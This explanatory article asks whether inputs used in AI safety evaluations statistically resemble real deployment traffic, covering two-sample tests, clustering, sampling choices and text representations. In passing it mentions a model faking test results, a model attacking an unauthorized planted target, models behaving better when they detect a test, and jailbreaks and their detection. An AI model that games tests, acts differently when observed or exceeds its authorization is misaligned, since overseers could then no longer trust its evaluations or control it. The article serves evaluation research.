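# Testing whether AI safety evaluations statistically match real deployment traffic

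## The claim that evaluation inputs resemble real use

Before releasing a language model, an AI developer tests it on a collection of inputs, called the evaluation set, and records what it does. Safety evaluations test for harmful behavior, such as explaining how to build a weapon, misreporting work to a user, or deleting files without permission. Developers publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a release, and regulators have begun to rely on these results. Deployment traffic is the inputs the model receives from users and tools after release. Evaluation results support a conclusion about real use only if something links the evaluation set to deployment traffic, and the most natural link is resemblance. Statisticians use two-sample tests to judge whether two collections of data come from the same source.

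Suppose a model gives no harmful output on 520 test prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The developer wants to use this result to draw conclusions about the millions of people who will soon use the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 independent trials gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the harm rate, or about one in 174, at 95 percent confidence. A model that failed on one prompt in a hundred would pass all 520 only 0.5 percent of the time, so the result is good evidence against harm that common. But a model that failed on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 59.4 percent of the time, and at that rate a service that answers ten million messages a day would produce ten thousand harmful outputs daily.

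Testing more prompts would tighten the limit, but it would still apply only to the harm rate among prompts like the 520. The evaluation set can be treated as a sample from a distribution Q, the frequencies with which each kind of prompt would appear if the process that produced the test prompts ran indefinitely. Deployment traffic is likewise a sample from a distribution P. For a given model, let h(x) be the probability that a fixed grader would judge its output on input x harmful. The harm rate under Q is the average of h over inputs from Q, written E_Q[h], and the harm rate under P is E_P[h]. The developer has an estimate of E_Q[h] but wants E_P[h]. The two rates are equal if Q and P are the same distribution. If nothing connects Q to P, Kaur proves in one line that a clean evaluation places no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment.

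It is also a mistake to confuse the prompts on the list with Q itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions the set contains, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Neither quantity measures performance on P, because the wider population still consists of the kind of question that benchmark writers produce, which may be quite different from the kind that users send.

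The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how much evaluation inputs can differ from real use. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the solver must extract a hidden string, and planted a second copy of the string in surrounding infrastructure that the model was not authorized to attack. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI wrote that this does not establish that Astra "would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", since the test covered two planted services during unusually difficult exercises. When the company instead replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra, its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, or 0.063 percent.

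### Stress tests and frequency estimates

Whether the gap between Q and P matters depends on what the evaluation is for. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes two goals that developers usually pursue together. One is to stress-test the model by putting it in situations that are very unlikely to arise in ordinary traffic, such as a determined attack, to see how it responds. The other is to find out what the model does wrong in real use, and how often.

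Only the frequency estimate needs Q to resemble P. In a stress test, resemblance would be a defect, because a representative sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A faithful sample of one million conversations would miss it about nine times in ten. To learn how the model behaves in that situation, an evaluator has to construct it, which gives it far more weight in Q than in P.

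Developers often acknowledge in caveats that their evaluation inputs do not represent typical use. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a set of difficult conversations from real use, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set do not represent average production traffic. The set is useful for comparing one model with the next, which is how OpenAI uses it.

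Even that comparison can mislead when the aim is to forecast real use. Williams and colleagues checked whether scores on these deliberately difficult prompts could predict whether a given kind of disallowed content would become more or less common after a release. When the rate measured in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The prompts came from real users, but the way they were selected made them unrepresentative, so drawing inputs from real traffic does not guarantee that they resemble P either.

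Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79 percent) rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of prompts that a model passes or fails. Some benchmark papers call this proportion the probability of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues recommend "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead, and they use Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to show how a benchmark result can differ from the rate in real use. The model refused 97.8 percent of the self-harm prompts in a benchmark called AIR 2024. Self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 queries in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying that share by the 2.2 percent that the model did not refuse gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries. This calculation accounts for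 how often people raise the subject, but it still assumes that the benchmark's self-harm prompts resemble the ones people actually write.

Which of the two jobs matters more depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card for an earlier OpenAI model, the blogger Zvi wrote that he cares little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements so long as such outputs are rare in practice. Few people would reason that way about working instructions for a biological weapon, where even one success may be too many. The case for comparing Q with P is therefore strongest for harms that are tolerable individually but serious when they add up.

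### How a two-sample test works

A developer who wants a frequency estimate could read through some evaluation prompts and some user prompts and form an impression. A two-sample test puts a number on how surprising the differences between the samples would be if Q and P were identical. It begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that the analyst assumes until the data count strongly enough against it. Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, a review of 118 methods for comparing datasets, set the problem out in its general form. In the notation used here it reads

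H₀: Q = P against H₁: Q ≠ P,

where H₀ is the null hypothesis and H₁ the alternative.

Suppose the analyst picks ten inputs at random from the evaluation set and ten from the deployment logs, and marks each input that contains a request for something forbidden. The analyst marks eight of the evaluation inputs and two of the deployment inputs. The analyst then needs a test statistic, a single number that grows as the samples diverge, and can use the difference between the two counts, which is 6.

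A gap of 6 could arise by luck even if Q and P are the same. In that case, any ten of the twenty inputs were as likely as any other ten to be labeled "evaluation". There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty inputs into two groups of ten, and in 4,252 of them the counts differ by 6 or more in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4,252/184,756, or about 0.023. This is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the analyst fixes a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. Here the analyst rejects it and concludes that the evaluation and deployment inputs come from different distributions.

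A false positive, or type I error, occurs when the analyst rejects the null hypothesis although Q and P are identical. A threshold of 0.05 limits false positives to 5 percent of tests in which the null hypothesis is true. A false negative, or type II error, occurs when the analyst fails to reject the null hypothesis although Q and P differ. The threshold alone doesn't determine this risk, which also depends on how large the difference is and how much data there is. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true, so high power means few false negatives against that alternative.

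Small samples give a test very little statistical power. Suppose forbidden requests make up 60 percent of evaluation inputs and 40 percent of deployment inputs, a difference most people would call large. The test above detects it about one time in twenty with ten inputs from each side, and roughly three times in four with a hundred from each side. Differences in rare events are even harder to detect. Kaur calculated the power of existing benchmarks for a related task, distinguishing a model with a 1 percent harm rate from one with a 0.5 percent rate. A set the size of AdvBench has 22.6 percent power, and reaching 80 percent takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

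These calculations assume that the inputs are independent draws, as do most of the methods in the review by Stolte and colleagues. Evaluation sets often violate this assumption because they contain many variants of a modest number of templates, and ten variants may provide little more information than one prompt. If all eight forbidden requests in the example were rewordings of a single template, shuffling the twenty labels one by one would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The usual correction divides the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within families. By Kaur's figures, 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. Deployment traffic also has families, since one user may send hundreds of related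 messages.

### What a result allows the developer to say

An analyst comparing Q with P may find a difference, find no difference, or show that the distributions are similar. The last two are easily confused in reports, but the claim that evaluation inputs resemble real use requires showing similarity.

If the counts in the ten-and-ten example were six and four, the p-value would be 0.66 and the analyst would find no statistically significant difference. But the data would be compatible with equal shares, a gap of 20 percentage points, or a gap of 50, because the sample is too small to distinguish between them. An analyst could reliably get this result by collecting very little data, so it should not count as evidence of resemblance. To show similarity, the analyst must start by assuming a meaningful difference and collect enough data to reject that assumption. Tests of this kind, called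 equivalence tests, also require the analyst to decide how large a difference can be and still be negligible.

A finding of difference also needs care, because a large enough sample will nearly always produce one. An evaluation set and a month of traffic will almost never have exactly the same distribution, and a test can detect the difference even when it has no bearing on harm. With 100,000 inputs on each side, for example, a category that makes up 50.5 percent of one and 49.5 percent of the other produces a p-value below 0.00001.

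Kaur lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from behaviour under test: enough prompts, inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the set. A two-sample test provides evidence only about the second, and that evidence can be flawed in several ways, starting with the choice of samples before any calculation. For their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, employees, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. An evaluation set that matched this sample might still differ greatly from the excluded traffic.

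The analyst must next turn each input into numbers, such as word counts, but two samples can match on these measures and still contain different requests. The analyst must also choose a test statistic, which will be more sensitive to some differences than to others. The model may use cues that the analyst's measures omit to identify the evaluation as a test, and then behave better than it would in real use. Some differences, often including those involving dangerous requests, are too rare for any feasible sample to reveal. Failing to find a difference does not establish similarity. For that, the analyst must show that any difference falls within a margin, and someone must justify the margin. Even then, similar inputs would not establish the developer's claim about harm, because nearly all the harm may come from a share of traffic smaller than the margin.

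A developer whose evaluation set fails the comparison can reweight the results or replay real conversations with the new model, but both require further assumptions. The developer also controls the comparison, since it holds the logs, chooses the features and the margin, and can run the comparison as many times as it likes before publishing one result.

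## Drawing comparable samples from evaluations and live traffic

A company like OpenAI runs one model behind a chat application, a coding agent, and an API that other companies' software calls. People use these products for different things, so there is no single P until the analyst defines one. Survey statisticians call such a definition a sampling frame. It has to specify at least the product, the period, the languages and the unit that counts as one input. The analyst should fix all four before looking at any results, because changing any of them can create or remove a difference between Q and P.

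Language is the simplest case. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the public collection of that name, reports that 53 percent of turns were in English and another 25 percent were in Chinese or Russian. Almost any test would distinguish this traffic from an English evaluation set, even if users made the same requests in every language. The analyst can limit P to English, which answers a narrower question, or translate part of the evaluation set.

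### The unit of comparison

An evaluation prompt is often a single message that makes sense by itself, while a chat user's message, such as "make it shorter", often depends on earlier turns. Williams and colleagues therefore drew user turns at random from ChatGPT logs and kept the conversation up to each turn, a unit they call a conversation prefix.

Sampling by turn gives long conversations more weight than sampling by conversation. In WildChat, about 59 percent of conversations have only one turn, but they supply only about 23 percent of all turns because the average conversation has 2.52. OpenAI notes that some shares reported in its public Signals data on ChatGPT use differ from those in an earlier study because Signals samples uniformly over messages, whereas the earlier study took one random message from each sampled conversation. Either sampling unit is defensible, provided the analyst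 uses the same one for the harm rate.

Evaluations have a similar problem. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Of 328 prompts, four drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those scored that way. A claim about deployment requires the rate per response, since users receive individual responses, but four in 328 is a rate per prompt.

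Even the prefix is an awkward unit for coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, uses the delegated workflow as its unit of analysis, since the user hands over a task and the model carries it out. The full record of such a run, called a trajectory, can contain hundreds of tool calls, and much of its text comes from the model and its tools. Two trajectories can therefore differ because two models behaved differently, even if the users asked for the same thing. To compare inputs alone, the analyst can use the state at the start of the run, which includes the request, files, tools and permissions. This omits whatever the agent encounters later, including unexpected tool failures, which Williams and colleagues note often induce misaligned behavior.

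### How exclusions change P

Williams and colleagues filtered out whole products and kinds of conversation, and a little algebra shows what such filters do. Let e be the share of traffic that a filter removes, P_out the distribution of that traffic, and P_kept the distribution of the rest. Then P = (1 − e)P_kept + eP_out, and it follows that

TV(P, P_kept) = e × TV(P_out, P_kept),

where TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a filter removes 30 percent of traffic, and the removed part lies at a distance of 0.5 from the rest, an evaluation set that matched the kept traffic perfectly would still lie 0.15 from the whole. A filter does little damage if it removes very little, or removes inputs at random.

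OpenAI's filters excluded traffic by product line and user choice, not at random, and some of the excluded streams are large. Johnston and colleagues measured Codex's share of the text that OpenAI's models generated in ChatGPT and Codex. In June 2026 it was 16.5 percent for individual accounts and 63.3 percent for organizational ones. These figures measure output, so they do not give e directly. The kind of work also differs between the two products, since the model called an external tool in 60.3 percent of Codex turns and 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns.

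Enterprise traffic has its own mix of tasks. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that more than half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users used it for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. The volume of text generated for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, so a filter that excludes enterprise traffic may remove a great deal of text even if it removed little the year before.

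The effect of leaving out temporary chats is harder to judge. People may well use them for subjects they don't want on record. If so, the filter removes a disproportionate share of the sensitive requests that safety evaluations cover. The attachment filter exists because of a technical limit in OpenAI's processing pipeline, but it also removes every case where an uploaded document contains malicious instructions.

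Researchers who use public data face similar choices. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, started from WildChat's 1,039,785 transcripts and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped immediate refusals and anything the metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These exclusions suit the study's purpose, but an analyst who used the resulting sample as P for a safety comparison would lose most of the relevant requests.

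Developers have good privacy reasons not to let researchers read enterprise messages, but they can still measure this traffic. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million enterprise messages into task categories without any researcher reading individual messages. A developer could use the same approach to estimate e and to compare the excluded traffic with the evaluation set, at least by broad category.

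### Past traffic as a stand-in for future traffic

For a release decision, P should be the traffic the new model will receive. That traffic doesn't exist yet, so evaluators have to use past traffic instead. Williams and colleagues list several reasons the two can differ, including new applications, world events, new third-party tools, seasonal habits, and privacy changes that alter which data a company may sample. People may also send a more capable model requests they didn't bother sending to the old one.

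Agent use has changed so quickly that Codex traffic from January 2026 would have been a poor substitute for traffic from June. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly active Codex users increased more than fivefold between those months. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

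Chat traffic also drifts, though less sharply. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examines conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of tasks, while text generation rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. Individual users hardly changed their habits. The drift came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, so tracking a fixed group of accounts would have missed most of it.

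Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly misbehavior rates in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than it changed between adjacent deployments, although above the 75th percentile the changes between deployments were larger. The variation within a deployment doesn't isolate changes in user traffic, because OpenAI also updated its system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, while the models were in service. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers held the model fixed and replaced prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment with prefixes from GPT-5.4's. The largest resulting change in any category's rate was a factor of about 2.5.

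A long sampling window covers more seasonal variation, but recent traffic is likely to be closer to what the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long windows for most deployments and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. To check their forecasts for GPT-5.4, they decided in advance to use traffic from 7 to 21 days after release, which excludes the first week, when people may be trying out the new model.

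### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers outside the companies usually cannot sample the companies' live traffic. They rely mainly on WildChat and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection gathered from a free website.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
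| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in about half of conversations |
| Turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| User identifier | Scrambled (hashed) IP address | None |

WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in exchange for letting their conversations be released. They were not typical chatbot users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing made up 21.6 percent of conversations among WildChat's least active users, compared with 3.5 percent among Copilot's least active users. Programming made up 14.5 percent and 5.1 percent, respectively. Overall, WildChat most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.19 between WildChat's mix of subjects and that of the heaviest Copilot users, and 0.28 between WildChat's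 mix and that of light Copilot users.

LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration of Vicuna, an openly available model, and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models side by side. Most of the questions that Zheng and colleagues sampled were about coding and software. By contrast, 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages involved programming, according to a National Review report on a study by OpenAI and Harvard economists.

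Researchers disagree about what LMSYS-Chat-1M represents. Kaur uses 9,089 of its queries as a sample of ordinary use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe models and tend to enter adversarial and explicit prompts early in the session. The second description better fits the website where the conversations were collected. If it is right, LMSYS-Chat-1M is partly a record of informal testing, and comparing a safety benchmark with it probably understates how much the benchmark differs from everyday traffic.

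Both collections are also old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, estimate that WildChat is two to three years behind current use. About 67 percent of the conversations they sampled had two user turns or fewer, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. WildChat still gave them useful forecasts of ordinary chat failures, but much weaker ones of failures linked to agents. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything after August 2024 from their main analysis because the service had received so many automated requests.

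### Clusters of users and templates

Those automated requests are an extreme case of a general problem with repeated prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson defined a template as the same first 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations, and found that templates accounted for 39 percent of WildChat-4.8M. The most common one, which sets up a character for a chat group in an online game, appears 200,698 times. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, are also repeated. Zhao and colleagues found that only 211 users had used the same one 3,903 times in total.

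Messages from the same person also resemble each other, and because habits persist, spreading the sample over several months does not remove the resemblance. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures how much this resemblance increases the variance of the average score. The formula assumes that inputs come in clusters of m, each input's score has variance σ², and any two scores in a cluster have correlation ρ. The total score for a cluster then has variance mσ² from the individual scores plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing this sum by mσ², the variance if the scores were independent, gives the design effect.

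An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels of individual inputs, so it accounts only for the variation expected from independent inputs. If both samples have the design effect of 3.4 from Kaur's example (m = 25, ρ = 0.1), the true standard deviation of the difference in averages is √3.4, or about 1.84, times what the test assumes. A test of that difference at the 5 percent level would then reject a true null hypothesis about 29 percent of the time.

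The mean cluster size can understate the design effect when a few users send far more messages than the rest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages come from people who send one each, and the other 100 come from a single person. The mean cluster size is only 1.1, but for unequal clusters the formula needs the size-weighted mean, Σm²/Σm, which is 10.9. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 2, rather than the 1.01 given by the simple mean. ρ also depends on the feature. It may be close to 1 for language, since most people write in the same one every time, and much lower for message length.

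The remedy is to permute whole clusters, grouping the inputs by user or template and giving every input in a group the same label in each shuffle. This requires enough groups. With three groups from the evaluation and three from live traffic, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels leaves an absolute difference unchanged, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however many inputs each group contains.

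Cluster permutation also assumes that the clusters are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. An evaluation set with 20 templates of 25 prompts each has a different cluster structure from a traffic sample with hundreds of users who send one or two messages each, and the test may reject the null for that reason alone. Drawing one input per cluster avoids this problem, but it changes P, because a user who sends a thousand messages then counts the same as a user who sends one.

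LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so the analyst can only identify clusters by looking for near-duplicate text. WildChat has IP addresses, but they identify people imperfectly, and Hicke and Tomlinson removed about 677,000 conversations from addresses that many people seemed to share. When several users send the same template, the cautious choice is to merge them into one cluster, though this can leave very few clusters.

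### Comparing one week of traffic with another

Large samples nearly always reveal some difference between Q and P, so the analyst needs to know whether that difference is large compared with the ordinary variation in traffic. An easy way to find out is to compare weeks of traffic with each other, using the same filters, unit, features and sample sizes as in the comparison of Q with P. Twelve weeks of logs give 66 pairs of weeks. If the distances between weeks run from 0.01 to 0.03 on some measure, an evaluation set that lies 0.20 from a typical week differs from it far more than any two weeks differ from each other. An evaluation set at 0.025 would be within the normal range. The pairs share weeks, so their distances are not independent, and the range gives a point of comparison but not a p-value.

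Many people appear in both baseline weeks, and their habits make the weeks look more alike than they would if the users were different. To avoid this, the analyst should randomly assign each user to one week and drop that user's messages from the other. The gap between the weeks should also match the delay between sampling and release. If the evaluation has to represent traffic two months ahead, weeks two months apart are a better baseline than adjacent ones.

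A developer should choose the weeks in advance, because including a launch or a flood of automated requests would widen the normal range so much that almost any evaluation set would fall within it. Even an evaluation set that differs from traffic no more than one week of traffic differs from another could still give a misleading harm rate, because misbehavior rates in ChatGPT moved considerably from week to week.

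## Choosing a representation of the inputs

Statistical tests work on numbers, so an analyst who has drawn comparable samples must still turn each input x into a list of features, φ(x). The test then compares φ(Q), the distribution of the features among evaluation inputs, with φ(P), their distribution in deployment traffic. If Q and P are the same, φ(Q) and φ(P) must be the same too, so a difference in the features is real evidence of a difference in the inputs. But the features can match when the inputs do not. In terms of total variation distance,

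TV(φ(Q), φ(P)) ≤ TV(Q, P),

because every event that the features can describe is also an event about the inputs, while many events about the inputs have no description in the features. The left side can be 0 when the right side is 1.

Suppose an analyst compares 1,000 coding prompts from an evaluation with 1,000 coding requests from users, and φ(x) is the topic of x. Both samples contain 500 data analysis tasks, 300 web development tasks and 200 office automation tasks, so a test on topics gives a p-value of 1. But every evaluation prompt tells the model to save its code in a file named solution.py, because the grading software looks for that name. Only one user request does the same. The share of prompts with this instruction therefore differs by 99.9 percentage points between the samples. If the model fakes test results in 5 percent of the tasks that don't mention solution.py, and never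 in those that do, the evaluation will measure a faking rate of zero, while users will encounter faking in about 5 percent of tasks.

### What common representations leave out

Topic labels are easy to explain, but they record what people ask about, not how they ask. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) read 90 pairs of representative WildChat prompts from different periods, user groups and regions. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain explicit formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. Comparing topics would miss these patterns.

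Word counts keep more of the wording. The usual version, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in a prompt by a weight, ln(N/d), where N is the number of prompts in a reference collection and d is the number that contain the word. The weight stops common words such as "the" from dominating the comparison, but it can also hide a word that distinguishes the two samples. If the analyst computes the weights from the evaluation prompts in the example, "solution.py" occurs in all 1,000 of them and gets a weight of ln(1), or 0, which removes it from the comparison, though some software adds a constant to prevent this. The word's weight is 0.69 if computed from the two samples together and 6.9 if computed from the user requests alone. Word counts also ignore order, so "delete the logs, not the backups" and "delete the backups, not the logs" have identical features.

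Sentence embeddings handle paraphrase better. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies embeddings to windows of API traffic to detect attempts to copy a model through queries that each look ordinary. That task resembles comparing Q with P, because the evidence is in the whole collection of queries rather than in any single one.

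But training an embedding model to capture meaning does little to make it preserve style or format. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 ways of representing text on tasks that depend on style, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a top-five model on a leading benchmark for general text embeddings, scored 34.7 out of 100. TF-IDF counts of short sequences of characters and words scored 41.5, and the best specialized style model scored 50.8. Most of the datasets concern authorship, so these scores do not measure how well each method would separate evaluation prompts from user prompts. They do suggest that an analyst who relies only on a modern sentence embedding may miss differences that simple counts would reveal.

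Specialized style models also have weaknesses. LUAR-CRUD scored 77.6 at finding other texts by the same author, compared with 49.6 for StyleDistance. StyleDistance did better on a task that requires ignoring subject matter, scoring 44.0 to LUAR-CRUD's 19.8. An analyst could instead count function words such as "the" and "of", a traditional measure of style, but those counts would not reveal that every evaluation prompt contains the same file name.

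Long inputs are another problem because many embedding models accept only a limited amount of text, such as 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The analyst can cut off the excess, or embed the text in chunks and average the embeddings. In a multilingual test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, switching between these methods changed which style model scored best. The choice can matter even more for conversation prefixes, because cutting off the end of a long prefix removes the user's latest message, which the model has to answer.

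### AdvBench and HarmBench against LMSYS queries

In July 2026 Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench (a set of 400 harmful requests), with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur represented the inputs with both TF-IDF and a small sentence embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

The similarity of benchmark prompts to one another was 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with the embeddings. Their similarity to the LMSYS queries was 0.057 and 0.055, respectively. The two representations are very different, but with both, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries.

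Kaur also calculated two distances between the distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between samples. Sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one sample would have to move to form the other, averaged over many one-dimensional projections of the data. By these measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart and 0.014 to 0.020 from the LMSYS queries, so they were about as far from each other as from ordinary chat.

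Kaur takes the distances as confirmation that the benchmarks are separate from real traffic. But the similarity figures suggest that harmful requests form one tight group, apart from ordinary queries, and the distances fit poorly with this. If this grouping alone explained the distances, the two benchmarks should be much closer to each other than to the traffic.

The two kinds of measure conflict because they capture different properties. The similarity figures leave out how similar user queries are to one another, which is probably not very, since people ask about everything from code to cooking. Cooking questions picked from LMSYS-Chat-1M would also be more similar to each other than to the remaining queries, even though all of them are real traffic. A threefold gap in similarity therefore shows that the benchmarks are narrow, but a narrow set can still be a faithful sample of one part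 of P. The distances account for the spread within both samples, so they also reflect differences between two narrow sets. For example, HarmBench contains requests for copyrighted text and requests with a background passage, which may set it apart from AdvBench's short commands.

The analyst should therefore choose the metric to suit the question. The distances also need a baseline, such as the distance between two random halves of the LMSYS sample, calculated with the same metric and representation.

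Even a large distance would show only that the benchmarks differ from this particular traffic. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to the requests of real attackers, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

### Sensitivity to the embedding model

An analyst who settles on sentence embeddings still has dozens of models to choose from. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They had language models write prompts like those school social workers might send to a chatbot, then scored how closely the content matched 16 reference prompts written by social workers. A score near 1 means the generated prompts are about as close to the reference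 prompts as random resamples of the reference prompts are to each other, and a score of 0 means they are no closer than random points.

The researchers recalculated the scores for 252 generated datasets with seven embedding models. In every case, prompts that a language model wrote with detailed expert guidance scored higher than prompts from a simpler method. But the scores varied a great deal between models. Three small models designed for search gave averages of 0.91 for the guided prompts and 0.85 for the simpler ones, while the other four gave 0.66 and 0.54. With a passing score of 0.8, both methods would have passed with the search models and failed with the others.

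These scores still depended on the embedding model, even though they were already on a common scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because some embedding models place nearly all texts in a small region of the available space, so any two collections of text look close together compared with random points. Ordinary week-to-week variation in traffic is a better baseline because it shrinks along with the other distances in these models.

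Truong and colleagues scored writing style with a separate embedding. In interviews, six social workers strongly preferred the style of the guided prompts, but the automatic score did not reflect this. The researchers suggest that the reference prompts partly explain the mismatch. Several workers had refined them together, so they may not have been typical of what one person types into a chatbot. Even with a suitable representation, the comparison needs a reference sample that resembles real use.

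### Features from the model under test

The features can also come from the system under evaluation. An early study of this approach, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), used image classifiers. It altered sets of pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for instance by rotating the pictures, adding noise or removing some of one class, and recorded how often tests on different representations detected the change.

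Rabanser and colleagues got the best overall results by representing each image as the ten probabilities that a classifier assigned to its ten possible labels. With 500 images from the altered set, tests on these probabilities detected 65 percent of the changes, compared with 47 percent for tests on the raw pixels and 40 percent for tests on only the most probable label. These tests examined each feature separately. When the researchers used MMD to examine all the features together, they detected only 47 percent of the changes with the probabilities and 53 percent with features from an untrained neural network. The best representation therefore depended on the test as well as the data. The researchers left language for future work.

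The analyst can run the new language model on both samples of inputs and compare its responses. Williams and colleagues had an automated grader label each response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, which reduces a long text to 20 yes-or-no answers. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a related method that compares the outputs of two models and can detect meaningful changes in toxicity or translation quality with only hundreds of examples. To compare inputs instead, the analyst would keep the model fixed and change the prompts.

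Responses are more directly related to the harm rate than any feature of the prompts, but comparing them ignores almost everything else about the inputs. A set of chess problems and a set of tax questions would match on the rate of sexual content, since neither would produce any. Responses can also differ for reasons unrelated to the inputs. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors in their forecasts for GPT-5.4 came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from differences in the conversations.

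Hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer, are an intermediate option. Analysts use them because an input can affect the response only through them. If the model behaves differently when a prompt mentions solution.py, the file name must have changed some of these numbers, whether or not a separate embedding captures it. The last layer's state at the final token determines the probabilities of the next token, so if that state has the same distribution under Q and P, those probabilities do too. Extending this guarantee to a whole response requires the states at all layers and positions. Analysts usually lose the guarantee because they take one layer or average over the tokens.

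*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a two-sample test to hidden states, comparing a batch of incoming prompts with a reference sample that contains no attacks. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the method detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the features on which the batch and the reference sample differ. These features showed that the jailbreaks formed two groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in scaffolding, and that harmless prompts divided in the same way. For a developer comparing Q with P, such features would be more useful than a p-value, since they could point to a fixable fault in the evaluation.

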